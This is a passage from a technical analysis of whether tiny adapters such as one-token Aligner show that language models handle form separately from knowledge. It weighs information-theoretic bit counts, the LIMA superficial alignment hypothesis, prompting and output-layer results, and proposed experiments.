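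Some of the programs that worked were very short. The pretrained Olmo3 32B, an open model with public training data, reached 72.2% on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a long paragraph of plain text. No pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% on that test without adaptation.

Instruction following took more information than math. The pretrained Olmo3 7B reached its best score on IFEval, 68.5%, with $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits, or about 3 megabytes. Its best result on GSM8K took $5 \times 10^6$ bits, a fifth as many. With $10^5$ bits, its IFEval score was still far below its best. IFEval uses instructions that a program can check, and even a model with random weights could be trained to score 26.6%, presumably because weak or broken text satisfies some of the rules.

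After Olmo3's developers had aligned the model, making programs longer than $10^4$ bits hardly improved results on GSM8K or IFEval, because alignment had already made the behaviour possible to produce with a short program. But the alignment training included data made for both tests, so part of the effect may come from direct practice.

### The bits in a one-token adapter

One-token Aligner has 5,056 trainable parameters. Its safety training used 160,000 preference pairs, and its instruction training used the 52,000 Alpaca examples. The table compares their sizes, but the Alpaca row is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because it assumes 50 tokens per answer and 1 bit per token.

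| | Bits |
|---|---|
| One-token Aligner, 2 bits per parameter | about 10,000 |
| One-token Aligner, 16 bits per parameter | 80,896 |
| 160,000 preference labels | at most 160,000 |
| Alpaca answers | about 2.6 million |
| Rank-8 LoRA, 2 bits per parameter | 8.4 million |
| Rank-8 LoRA, 16 bits per parameter | 67 million |

Thinking Machines Lab's argument is about policy gradients and doesn't mention DPO, but similar reasoning applies. Both answers in a pair exist before anyone compares them, so the raters' judgement adds only the label that marks one as better, which has two possible values and so carries at most 1 bit.

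The one-token adapter therefore has too little room to memorise the labels one by one. Suppose that they were coin tosses, with no pattern to learn. An adapter with $B$ bits that reproduces $n$ such labels with an error rate of $e$ has to satisfy

$$n\,(1 - H(e)) \le B, \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

Even a perfect storage scheme would get only about 89% of the 160,000 labels right with 80,896 bits, and about 65% with 10,000 bits, which is not far above guessing. Rank-8 LoRA could store all the labels many times over.

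Real safety labels have patterns, and the limit doesn't prevent the adapter from learning them. A rule such as "prefer the answer that doesn't help with the crime" applies to thousands of pairs, and it may take very few bits if the frozen model already represents which answers would help. The bit count is therefore no reason to doubt that one-token Aligner came close to LoRA on safety. But because of the limit, an adapter that gets most of the labels right must have done so mainly by learning general patterns.

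For instruction following, the gap between the information in the training data and what the trainable parameters can hold is much wider. The Alpaca answers contain roughly 30 times as much information as one-token Aligner can hold even at 16 bits per parameter, while rank-8 LoRA can hold all of it at 2 bits per parameter. This could help explain why one-token Aligner trailed LoRA on instruction following but not on safety. The two experiments also used different tests and baselines, so the match with the theory may be a coincidence.

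The IFEval results fit less well with the claim that one token matches LoRA. A one-token adapter, together with the code to run it, is a program of about $10^5$ bits. At that length, Olmo3 7B was still far below its best score. Rank-8 LoRA takes $6.7 \times 10^7$ bits, which is more than Olmo3 7B needed to reach its best score. If LLaMA 2 7B behaved the same way, and if the programs in the study were the shortest possible, LoRA should have beaten one-token Aligner easily, but it won by only a small margin in the Aligner paper's own test.

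Part of the explanation may be that the tests measure different things. A model fails an IFEval instruction to avoid commas if it uses even one, whereas GPT-4 could judge an answer to a Vicuna question on its general quality. FourierFT also matched LoRA on the Vicuna questions with 64,000 parameters, which take about a million bits, far fewer than the IFEval peak required. Answering open-ended questions like these may need less information than following exact rules.

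The other possibility is that much shorter programs exist for IFEval and nobody has found them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not try prefix tokens, steering vectors or TinyLoRA. Adapters gave the best results only at the longest program lengths, so the scores around $10^5$ bits mostly show what prompts and small sets of examples can do. The researchers also tried combining a few examples with a few trained numbers, but this did not improve on their earlier results. They point out that those results may be close to the best possible, or the combination may have been a poor idea.

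Training a one-token prefix on Olmo3 7B with the study's 37,000 instruction examples would be a useful next step and would take little compute. A score close to 68.5% on IFEval would prove that about $10^5$ bits are enough. A low score would be evidence against this adapter and training method, but another program of the same length might still succeed.

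## Form and content: definitions and tests

A short program can change a model's tone or raise its accuracy in mathematics, so the size of an adaptation doesn't show whether it changed form or content. Zhou and colleagues still concluded from their one-token results that language models handle form separately from knowledge. Whether they are right depends on what counts as form, and researchers have defined it in ways that classify important cases differently.

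### Three definitions

The Aligner paper defines form as whatever a prompt could in principle achieve, with or without examples, so what counts as form depends on the model. A task that no prompt could elicit from a 2019 model may be easy to elicit from a 2026 model, and would then have changed from content to form.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) define form more narrowly, as style or format. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They infer that a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. The hypothesis doesn't imply that a few trainable parameters are enough, and they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model without an adapter in their experiment.

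An older definition comes from research on perception, and the Aligner paper appeals to it. Tenenbaum and Freeman (1996), in *Separating Style and Content*, describe an observation $z$, such as the image of a letter, with a bilinear model:

$$z = \sum_i \sum_j x_i\, y_j\, w_{ij}$$

Here $x$ describes the content (which letter it is), $y$ describes the style (the font), and the vectors $w_{ij}$ determine how the two combine. Given a few letters in a new font, the model can estimate $y$ and then draw the rest of the alphabet. *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models* (2000) reports promising results on spoken vowels, fonts and faces in new lighting. Form in this sense is whatever a model can learn from some content and carry over to new content. A change of form need not shift every output by the same amount. For example, if style and content are single numbers multiplied together,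 changing the style from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the output when the content is 3 and 5 when it is 5.

Of four test cases, the definitions agree only on a correct answer in the wrong format:

| Case | Prompting | Style or format | Separable factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | Form | Only the polite wording is form | Form if one setting works for all requests |
| A step-by-step solution | Form if a prompt can produce it | The layout is form, the calculations are not | Form if the method carries over to new problems |
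| A correct answer in the wrong format | A fault of form | A fault of form | A fault of form |
| A changed moral judgement | Form | Neither form nor knowledge | Form if it carries over to new dilemmas |

LIMA's definition does not clearly cover a changed moral judgement. A model that used to advise lying to a friend and now advises honesty has neither learned a fact nor changed the format of its answers. The definition could cover this change if pretraining taught the model how people with either view would answer and alignment selected one of them, but "format" would then include the substance of an answer, and little except new knowledge could count as evidence against the hypothesis.

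The prompting definition has a different problem, because a prompt can also supply facts. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on questions about 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended. The base model answered 8% of direct questions correctly, and 49% when the prompt described the event. By the Aligner paper's definition, learning the news would be a change of form. Requiring the same prompt for every question doesn't solve this, since that prompt could list all 100 events. Limiting the prompt's length would help, and task complexity is based on a similar idea.

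### From a thousand examples to three

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 selected or specially written examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. Human raters compared the resulting model, LIMA, with leading systems from April 2023 on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because LIMA's were also more carefully selected.

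Preferences between open-ended answers may mostly measure form, though. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's only 0.24% of the time. A model can win most comparisons while getting most answers wrong. But on questions that require two facts in sequence, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%.

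Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared aligned and base models token by token. They generated answers from an aligned model, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, by taking its most likely token at each position. They then gave the base model the question and the answer up to each position, and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's next token. Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and the models differed most near the start of an answer.

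These percentages make the change look smaller than it is. In a 200-token answer, the base model would have chosen a different token about 45 times. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which other moves to change could be very complicated. The base model also continues text the aligned model has written, so it never has to plan the answer. Lin and colleagues count words of refusal as stylistic, which makes refusal a matter of style by definition.

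Their prompting experiment bears more directly on the Aligner paper's definition. URIAL is a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, with general instructions for an assistant and three examples whose answers follow a careful style. OpenAI models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including factual accuracy, engagement and safety. These are the averages:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
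|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no general instructions, so much of URIAL's gain seems to come from style. URIAL also raised that model's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29, and a version with eight examples raised it to 4.97. The 70B model reached 4.88 with a single example about renewable energy, although the general instructions covered refusing. Refusals are therefore largely form in the prompting sense. Mathematics and programming are less clear. Models with URIAL remained weak at both, and Lin and colleagues say such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

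*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) reports a stronger result. When prompted with examples and rough content hints, base models wrote answers that were as similar to aligned models' answers as the aligned models' answers were to each other. This shows that base models can produce such answers, but because the hints supply some of the content, it doesn't show whether changing the form alone would be enough.

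### Following instructions without training on them

Hewitt and colleagues removed the instructions from the LIMA examples and fine-tuned models on the answers alone. Such training can show a model what good answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which question. They also fine-tuned models on a single narrow task. A judge model then compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on the full LIMA examples, correcting for length:

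| Change to Llama 2 7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training on answers only | 43.3% |
| Training on mathematics problems | 23.7% |
| Training on poems | 22.9% |
| Training on Python code | 16.9% |
| Training on recipes | 14.6% |
| Training on chess games | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% |

The result of training on answers alone supports LIMA's hypothesis, because the link between questions and answers must have come from pretraining. In a further test that also supports it, the base model gave an instruction's real answer a higher probability than another answer chosen at random 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. The result of training on answers alone would be less surprising if the pretraining data included instructions, as some developers' data now does. But OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included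 them, had a similar win rate of 43.7%.

The hand-written rules are the clearest case of changing form alone. Their probabilities $p_{\text{rules}}$ multiply those of the base model:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all tokens $w$ add up to one. The rules gradually raise the probability of ending the answer, discourage repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens by the same factor at every step. None of the rules depends on the question, so they can't contain knowledge about it. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The result is still modest, and Hewitt and colleagues consider only one of their three printed sample answers really good.

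The narrow training tests whether form is separable from content, and the results are mixed. Models trained on poems or recipes mostly gave ordinary answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the names of US states, which suggests that they had not learned the form as a style independent of content. However, models trained on mathematics problems often ended other answers with four hash signs and a number, as their training examples did, and models trained on chess games answered almost everything with a chess game.

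An, Kim and Kim (2024) report in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* that models trained only on responses can recognise and reject unsafe requests. Their ability to recognise these requests must then come from pretraining, which fits LIMA's hypothesis even if a refusal is more than a format.

### What LoRA learns from instruction data

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied the token comparison to rank-8 LoRA and full fine-tuning. They compared the base and fine-tuned models' predictions using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With LoRA, the divergence was concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence and then dropped sharply. Full fine-tuning changed predictions throughout the sentence.

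Increasing LoRA's training set from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 didn't significantly change any of five scores from GPT-4, including factual accuracy. Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples also answered more factually than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. Ghosh and colleagues found that when fully fine-tuned models made things up, they often borrowed words from training examples on similar subjects. The researchers conclude that LoRA teaches a model how to begin a response, and the rest comes from pretraining.

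This supports LIMA's hypothesis for LoRA on these datasets, but full fine-tuning evidently changed content too, often for the worse. The contrast may be partly due to the learning rate, which was the same for both methods. LoRA usually needs a much higher one, so it may have changed so little because its steps were too small. LoRA can change more than sentence openings in other settings, since it matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics.

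If LoRA mainly learned form from such data, a much smaller adapter could match it without learning any content. Aligner's instruction-following test used Alpaca, one of the datasets Ghosh and colleagues studied.

### Accuracy that keeps rising

Raghavendra and colleagues tested LIMA's inference that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or two-step questions. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

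$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but the curves show that performance had not levelled off after a few hundred examples.

GPT-4o then classified the mistakes of Llama 3 models. Format errors dropped within the first 100 examples and changed little after that, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. A model can therefore quickly learn to avoid giving correct answers in the wrong format, as LIMA's definition predicts.

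Better reasoning scores may mean that training made an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one, as seems to have happened when Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 16-parameter adapter for Qwen2.5 7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also object that the hypothesis never required quick saturation, since reaching a good score may take little information even if the best possible score takes far more.

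The result of the experiment with news events is harder to explain as greater reliability. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on two-step questions about older facts, then asked it two-step questions about the new events, with the relevant event in the prompt. It answered 71% correctly, compared with 34% for the base model and 48% for a model trained on the LIMA examples. General question-answering style could account for the rise from 34% to 48%. Whether the further rise to 71% counts as form or content depends on how one classifies step-by-step solutions. The training examples taught the model to recall the event and then write out each sub-question, which is a layout but also changes what the model computes before it answers.

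### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, propose a more technical boundary. They call a change superficial if it affects only the final matrix, which turns the model's last vector into token scores. The base model's layers, $f_b$, stay frozen, and training adds $\Delta W_b$ to the output matrix $W_b$:

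$$\text{scores} = (W_b + \Delta W_b)\, f_b(x)$$

The training goal was to imitate the token probabilities of the aligned model, so that the experiment would recover parts of alignment and add nothing new. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| Base with URIAL | 4.9% | 7% | 41% |
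| Base trained on LIMA | 5.8% | 84% | 42% |
| Base with new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| Aligned (Llama 2 Chat) | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |

The new output layer recovered all of the safety gain but only about half of the mathematics gain. In the 13B model, it recovered 62% of the mathematics gain and two-thirds of the gain in true and informative answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial for safety but not for reasoning.

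The results in the LIMA row suggest that a few examples can teach style without reliably teaching refusal. LIMA reported safe answers to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts after training that included 13 examples of refusals. When a smaller model trained on the same data was given openly harmful requests, 84% of its answers were harmful.

One printed problem shows what the output layer could and couldn't change. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at $80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find" and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894. The aligned model gave the right total, $694. When the base model received the aligned model's answer up to that total, it still favoured 8 as the next digit, so the remaining difference was in a token that determined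 whether the answer was correct, not its style.

The example also shows how form can improve content. The new layer changed only which tokens the model produced, but the frozen layers then computed the right subtotals from the new text. Step-by-step layout is therefore superficial by this definition, even though it makes the model more accurate.

This boundary is questionable. An output matrix for Llama 2 7B has 131 million entries, about 26,000 times as many as one-token Aligner has parameters, so a change that counts as superficial can be very large, while a small shift in a middle layer would count as deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that retraining the output layer of Olmo3 7B gave neither a short program nor high accuracy on GSM8K, and they see no reason to restrict superficial changes to that layer. The missing half of the mathematics gain might then be an ability the base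 model already has but a new output layer can't bring out.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that form can be a separable factor. A version of the output change learned from a smaller model could help align a larger one. After further training damaged a model's safety, reattaching the extracted part restored 88% of alignment's effect without lowering the model's MMLU score.

### Separate directions

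If form and content are separate inside a model, changing one should leave the other intact. Agarwal and Choudhury came close to testing this with a moral judgement when they reversed a model's preference between two values while keeping its answer format. Preference and format were therefore at least partly separable in their adapters. This is evidence against treating a moral judgement as just another format, though the model's answers were only "A" or "B".

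The angle between two updates is much weaker evidence. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the style and knowledge directions could easily be nearly perpendicular even if the model used them together. A convincing test would change the style direction and measure factual accuracy, then change the knowledge direction and measure style.

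## Does a one-token adapter show that form and content are separate?

The Aligner paper does not test separation by changing a model's form and checking whether its knowledge stays intact. Zhou and colleagues instead infer it from how small their adapter is and how well it works. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One token is too small to hold knowledge.
2. The token acts on the whole network.
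3. It performs about as well as LoRA on alignment tasks.
4. It has no such advantage in mathematics.
5. The model therefore handles form "orthogonally" to knowledge and reasoning.

In their view, LoRA and LLaMA-Adapter could not support this conclusion, because both have separate parameters for each layer and enough of them to store some knowledge. They add that Aligner's success would be hard to explain if models had no separate form component.

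A simpler explanation is that the frozen model may already be capable of the behaviour that alignment training rewards, so a small shift is enough to bring it out. This explains the alignment results equally well, without assuming that the model separates form from knowledge. A small change can also affect content. In the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, strengthening one direction changed what the model talked about, whatever the user asked. The argument that form and content are separate therefore depends more on the contrast with mathematics than on the size of the token.

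### Whether one token can hold knowledge

Zhou and colleagues write that using a single token "essentially rules out the possibility of retaining any knowledge", but later experiments show that a vector of this size can hold a long text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a language model and trained one input vector for each text they wanted it to reproduce. With the trained vector, Llama 3.1 8B predicted at least 99% of the tokens in texts of up to 1,568 tokens. It did as well on stories published after its release, so it was not simply recalling its pretraining data.

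To measure how much information came from the vector itself, they also used sequences of random words, which a language model can't guess. The longest sequence the model could reproduce was 792 tokens, and the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by about 4,541 bits. The vector has 4,096 entries, as many as Aligner's token, so it held about 1.1 bits per entry. A fact that picks one of 1,000 equally likely names takes about 10 bits, so 4,541 bits are enough for roughly 450 such facts.

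The best reply is that reproducing a text is different from knowing what it says. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues point out in *Progressive Cramming* (2026) that the 99% figure comes from a test that supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step. When Llama 3.1 8B had to generate the 1,568 tokens by itself, average accuracy fell to 40%, because one early mistake usually ruined everything after it. When they changed the training to add one token at a time, the model reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens without errors.

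These vectors made the model worse at other tasks. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell moderately even when the prompt also contained the original text, and the model almost completely lost the ability to answer by generating text. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's performance. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector steers the model through one particular sequence without giving it information it can use flexibly.

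Petrov and colleagues prove that a transformer could in principle do more with one vector. They construct weights that use the vector as a lookup table, with a separate answer for each possible one-token question. But they designed these weights only for the proof, and a pretrained model may have no such mechanism.

The weaker premise that most of the knowledge in Aligner's answers comes from the frozen weights must be true, because a few thousand numbers can't contain everything a model needs to explain quantum computing. But this is also true of LoRA. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-8 adapter in these experiments holds about one megabyte, which is far too little for general knowledge. The weaker premise therefore doesn't make Aligner special evidence that form and content are separate.

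### What acting on the whole network shows

Zhou and colleagues compare Aligner to matrix factorisation, which can split data into a sparse factor for form and other factors for knowledge. They accept that nobody can factorise a large language model this way, but they think a small component that influences all the others should count as the practical equivalent if it performs equally well.

The shared token reaches 30 of the 32 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, but the adapter also trains 960 gates that each act on a single attention head, so 19% of its trained parameters are local. LLaMA-Adapter has no shared component, yet it did slightly better than one-token Aligner on instruction following. A shared token would be evidence of a global form component if it clearly beat a local adapter of the same size, but the alignment experiments don't include that comparison.

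A local adapter of about this size is easy to build. One prefix token in a single layer, with a gate for each head, has $4{,}096 + 32 = 4{,}128$ parameters. In later steering experiments by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, a vector of 4,096 numbers in one layer often raised accuracy in mathematics. A small adapter can evidently have a large effect without direct access to every layer.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that form affects the reasoning process globally. This may even be evidence against independence, because if they are right, changing form should also change reasoning. Their comparison with the brain's prefrontal regions, which contribute to moral judgement and connect to many other regions, has the same problem, because being connected to many regions doesn't make a region independent of them. The comparison may still be a good source of design ideas.

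### The mathematics test

For the contrast with reasoning, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned adapters on MetaMath and scored them on GSM8K, with one worked example in the prompt. Versions of Aligner with fewer parameters than LLaMA-Adapter always scored lower than it did. A version with 300 tokens scored about the same, and its size is identical:

$$300 \times 4{,}096 + 960 = 1{,}229{,}760$$

LLaMA-Adapter trains 300 vectors, ten for each of 30 layers. Aligner, with the same number of vectors, lets every layer use all 300. Comparing the two directly tests the effect of sharing vectors across layers, which neither helped nor hurt.

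Zhou and colleagues had predicted that if form is separate from reasoning, Aligner would have no advantage in mathematics and might do worse. This prediction is hard to refute, because only Aligner doing better would have counted against it. Anyone who thought mathematics simply requires more new information than instruction following would have predicted the same result.

The argument also needs evidence that sharing helps with form, but the paper doesn't test this with adapters of equal size. On instruction following, it compares a small Aligner with a large LLaMA-Adapter, and the one-token version falls slightly short there too. Aligner may keep a larger share of the improvement on instructions than on mathematics, but the paper can't show this because it doesn't report the untrained model's score on instruction following. Differences between adapters are also easier to miss on instruction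 following, because two answers to an open question can differ in quality without GPT-4 clearly preferring either, whereas a GSM8K answer is right or wrong.

The result may also depend on the training method. MetaMath supplies example solutions to imitate, and the 13-parameter TinyLoRA adapter gained about twice as much on GSM8K from rewards as from imitation. The Aligner paper proposes using Aligner as a probe, where a task counts as form if one token is enough. Such a probe could classify GSM8K as reasoning after one kind of training and as form after another.

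Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may already have the knowledge needed for GSM8K, so that only its "style" has to change, for example towards longer solutions. This explanation could be used to defend the separation argument, but it makes mathematics partly form, so the contrast that the argument depends on becomes much weaker. They also found that larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score. The same task could therefore count as reasoning for a small model and as form for a larger one.

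Form and content are hard to tell apart in the steering vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they looked for the output tokens whose directions were closest to the vectors. These included "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation" in layer 17, and "because", "therefore" and "however" in layer 30. Writing "therefore" is a matter of style, but it may also lead the model to work out another step. The analysis is only a rough guide to what the vectors change because, as they acknowledge, it ignores what later layers do with the vector.

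A small adapter that works is a sign that the model already had most of the ability it needed, whether for writing in a certain way or for solving problems. LLaMA 2 7B had little mathematical ability to bring out, since even its aligned version solved less than a quarter of GSM8K problems in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. That alone may explain why small adapters did badly at mathematics on this model.

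### MMLU scores close to guessing

Zhou and colleagues also tested their Alpaca-trained models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The last two columns give each adapter's improvement over the base model as a share of LoRA's improvement.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 13B accuracy | Share of LoRA's gain, 7B | Share of LoRA's gain, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2555 | 0.2928 | – | – |
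| Aligner, one token | 0.2866 | 0.3281 | 32% | 43% |
| Aligner, ten tokens | 0.3285 | 0.3443 | 75% | 63% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 0.3587 | 0.3601 | 106% | 82% |
| LoRA | 0.3531 | 0.3751 | 100% | 100% |

They had expected the larger adapters to do slightly better, and write that Aligner underperforms "but not by much". But one token produced less than half of LoRA's improvement at both model sizes. If they used all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.004, so the 0.067 gap at 7B is far too large to be chance variation between questions. That gap is much clearer than any difference in the instruction-following tests.

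What the scores measure is less clear. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 0.25, and the 7B base model did hardly better than that. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

By this formula, $k$ is under 1% for the 7B base model, 5% with one-token Aligner and 14% with LoRA. Alpaca isn't designed to teach subjects such as law or chemistry, so the model is unlikely to have learned many of these answers from LoRA training. The base model probably contained more of this knowledge than its score reflected, and training helped it give answers in the form the test required.

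If the improvement was in answer format, one token learned much less of the format than LoRA did. That would weaken the claim that one token is enough for form, since all the definitions in the previous section count a correct answer in the wrong format as a fault of form. Zhou and colleagues consider it possible that the improvement was in reasoning, because Alpaca's answers often proceed step by step. If so, an adapter meant for form also improved reasoning.

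A narrower version of the premise could still hold despite the first problem. None of these models were trained on multiple-choice questions, so their scores measure a side effect of Alpaca training, and a one-token adapter might match LoRA if it were trained directly on the format. Comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters, and shuffling the options, would remove much of the uncertainty about format.

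### Why the trained vectors were nearly identical

Of the 4,096 entries in Aligner's token, 2,408 were identical after training on Alpaca and on MetaMath. These matching entries are probably left over from before training, though Zhou and colleagues took them as a sign that adaptation needs very little change. If each vector had started from separate random values, drawn from a standard normal distribution and stored in the 16-bit format bf16, only about four entries would have matched by chance. Both training runs therefore almost certainly started from the same vector, and more than half of its entries either never changed or changed identically. The paper does not report the starting values, so this is an inference.

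Rounding could explain why so many entries did not change. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that a bf16 number has only eight significant bits, so the gap between neighbouring values is between 1/256 and 1/128 of the number's size. An update smaller than half that gap is lost. For example, adding 0.003 to 1.5 gives 1.503, which rounds back to 1.5. A hundred such updates should add up to 0.3, but the stored number never changes. In that paper's experiments on robot-control models, rounding erased 79% to 99% of updates at a learning rate of 0.0001.

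LLaMA-Adapter's usual learning rate is 90 times higher, but whether bf16 storage keeps an update depends on the update's size relative to the stored value. If the entries started near 1, a full step at that rate would change them by about 0.9%, and many actual steps would be much smaller. Bf16 would round away updates below 0.2% to 0.4%. Public training code for LLaMA-Adapter used both a fixed random seed and bf16 storage, which would produce the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found, but it is uncertain whether they used the same settings.

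The gates would not have this problem at first. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) notes that larger weights need proportionally larger updates to change. Every gate starts at zero, so even a tiny update registers. This makes it more plausible that the gates did much of the adapting. If so, the trained component was much less global than the argument assumes.

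The Aligner paper's figure of about 100 tuned parameters is too low even without counting the gates, because the two tokens differ in 1,688 entries. Most of these differences may be small, but many small differences can add up.

Similar vectors are also weak evidence about how a model represents tasks. In Aligner, nearly identical tokens can have different effects because the gates can differ. And when Tarasov and colleagues trained vectors from the same starting point to reproduce the same text, changing only the learning rate, the vectors worked equally well but ended up far apart and almost perpendicular.

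### Calling values form

Zhou and colleagues provisionally counted human preferences as form before their experiments. After one-token Aligner came close to LoRA on safety, they wrote that this confirmed the role of value alignment as form alignment.

This reasoning is circular if the safety result also counts as evidence that form and content are separate. It would treat values as form to show that form needs only one token, then conclude that values are form because one token was enough. The paper's abstract does cite both instruction following and value alignment in support of the separation.

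We can avoid this circularity by calibrating the probe on tasks whose type is already known before applying it to values. Instruction following would be the known case of form, and mathematics the known case of reasoning. The method is reasonable, but two tasks are very few for calibration, and the mathematics result may depend on the model and the training method. Zhou and colleagues suggest also using the probe on molecule generation, where there is even less agreement about what counts as form.

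They also describe safety preferences as deeply rooted in human values, unlike the more superficial formatting in instruction following. Both statements could be true, because a value can matter a great deal to people and still take few trained parameters to bring out in a model whose training data included many moral arguments. But then "form" means only that the change took few parameters, not that it was superficial or separate from anything else.

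Their hope of controlling a model's values separately from its abilities depends on the stronger meaning. Changing the tokens would have to leave the abilities intact, and the values would have to survive new training on abilities. The paper reports neither test for its safety-trained models. Its MMLU scores come from models trained on Alpaca.

### What "orthogonal" would have to mean

In geometry, two directions are orthogonal if they meet at a right angle. For a form direction $u$ and a knowledge direction $v$, researchers would check whether

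$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

is close to zero. The paper reports no such angle. It compares trained vectors with each other, but it never identifies a direction for knowledge or reasoning. The angle would be easy to calculate for two one-token adapters, because each adds one fixed shift $b^\ell$ per layer. Researchers could compare the shifts from Alpaca and MetaMath layer by layer, and the result would include the effect of the gates, which a comparison of the tokens leaves out.

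Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent, however. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of directions that both influence refusal. Intervening on either direction changed how strongly later layers represented the other, even though the two were perpendicular where the researchers intervened. The paper therefore proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that intervening on either direction leave the representation of the other unchanged throughout the network.

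Zhou and colleagues may have meant only that form is a factor that can vary while knowledge stays the same, as in the bilinear models they cite. This looser claim is more plausible for language models, but it needs evidence that one learned form works across many subjects. Aligner's good answers to varied questions are some evidence of this, though limited, because Alpaca already covers many subjects.

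### Experiments that could decide the matter

Researchers could repeat the mathematics comparison by training one, ten and 300 shared tokens, along with local adapters of matching size, on both a formatting task and mathematics. They would train with example answers and with rewards separately, and report each adapter's improvement as a share of the best adapter's. If form and content are separate, one token should be enough for formatting but not for mathematics under either training method. If one token is also enough for mathematics when training uses rewards, adapter size is measuring something other than form.

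Swapping parts between trained adapters would show what the token contributes. One adapter could combine the token trained on MetaMath with the gates trained on Alpaca, and another could do the reverse. If the model behaves like the adapter that supplied the gates, the shared token carries little information about the task. The test needs no further training if the original adapters still exist.

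One could test knowledge storage directly by training one-token Aligner on invented facts, such as the birthplaces of people who don't exist. The test questions should use new wording and sometimes require combining two facts, so that reproducing a memorised sentence isn't enough. The random-word experiments suggest that a few hundred simple facts might fit, but a constant shift may give the frozen model no way to look them up. If the adapter learned many of them while the model's other abilities stayed intact, the premise that one token can't hold knowledge would be false. If it learned none while a LoRA of similar size learned many, the reason would be the adapter's design, not its size.

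Independence itself needs a test with two adapters. One would be a one-token adapter $F$ trained on a style, and the other a LoRA adapter $K$ trained on new facts. With $s$ as accuracy on those facts, researchers would measure the base model, each adapter alone and both together, and calculate

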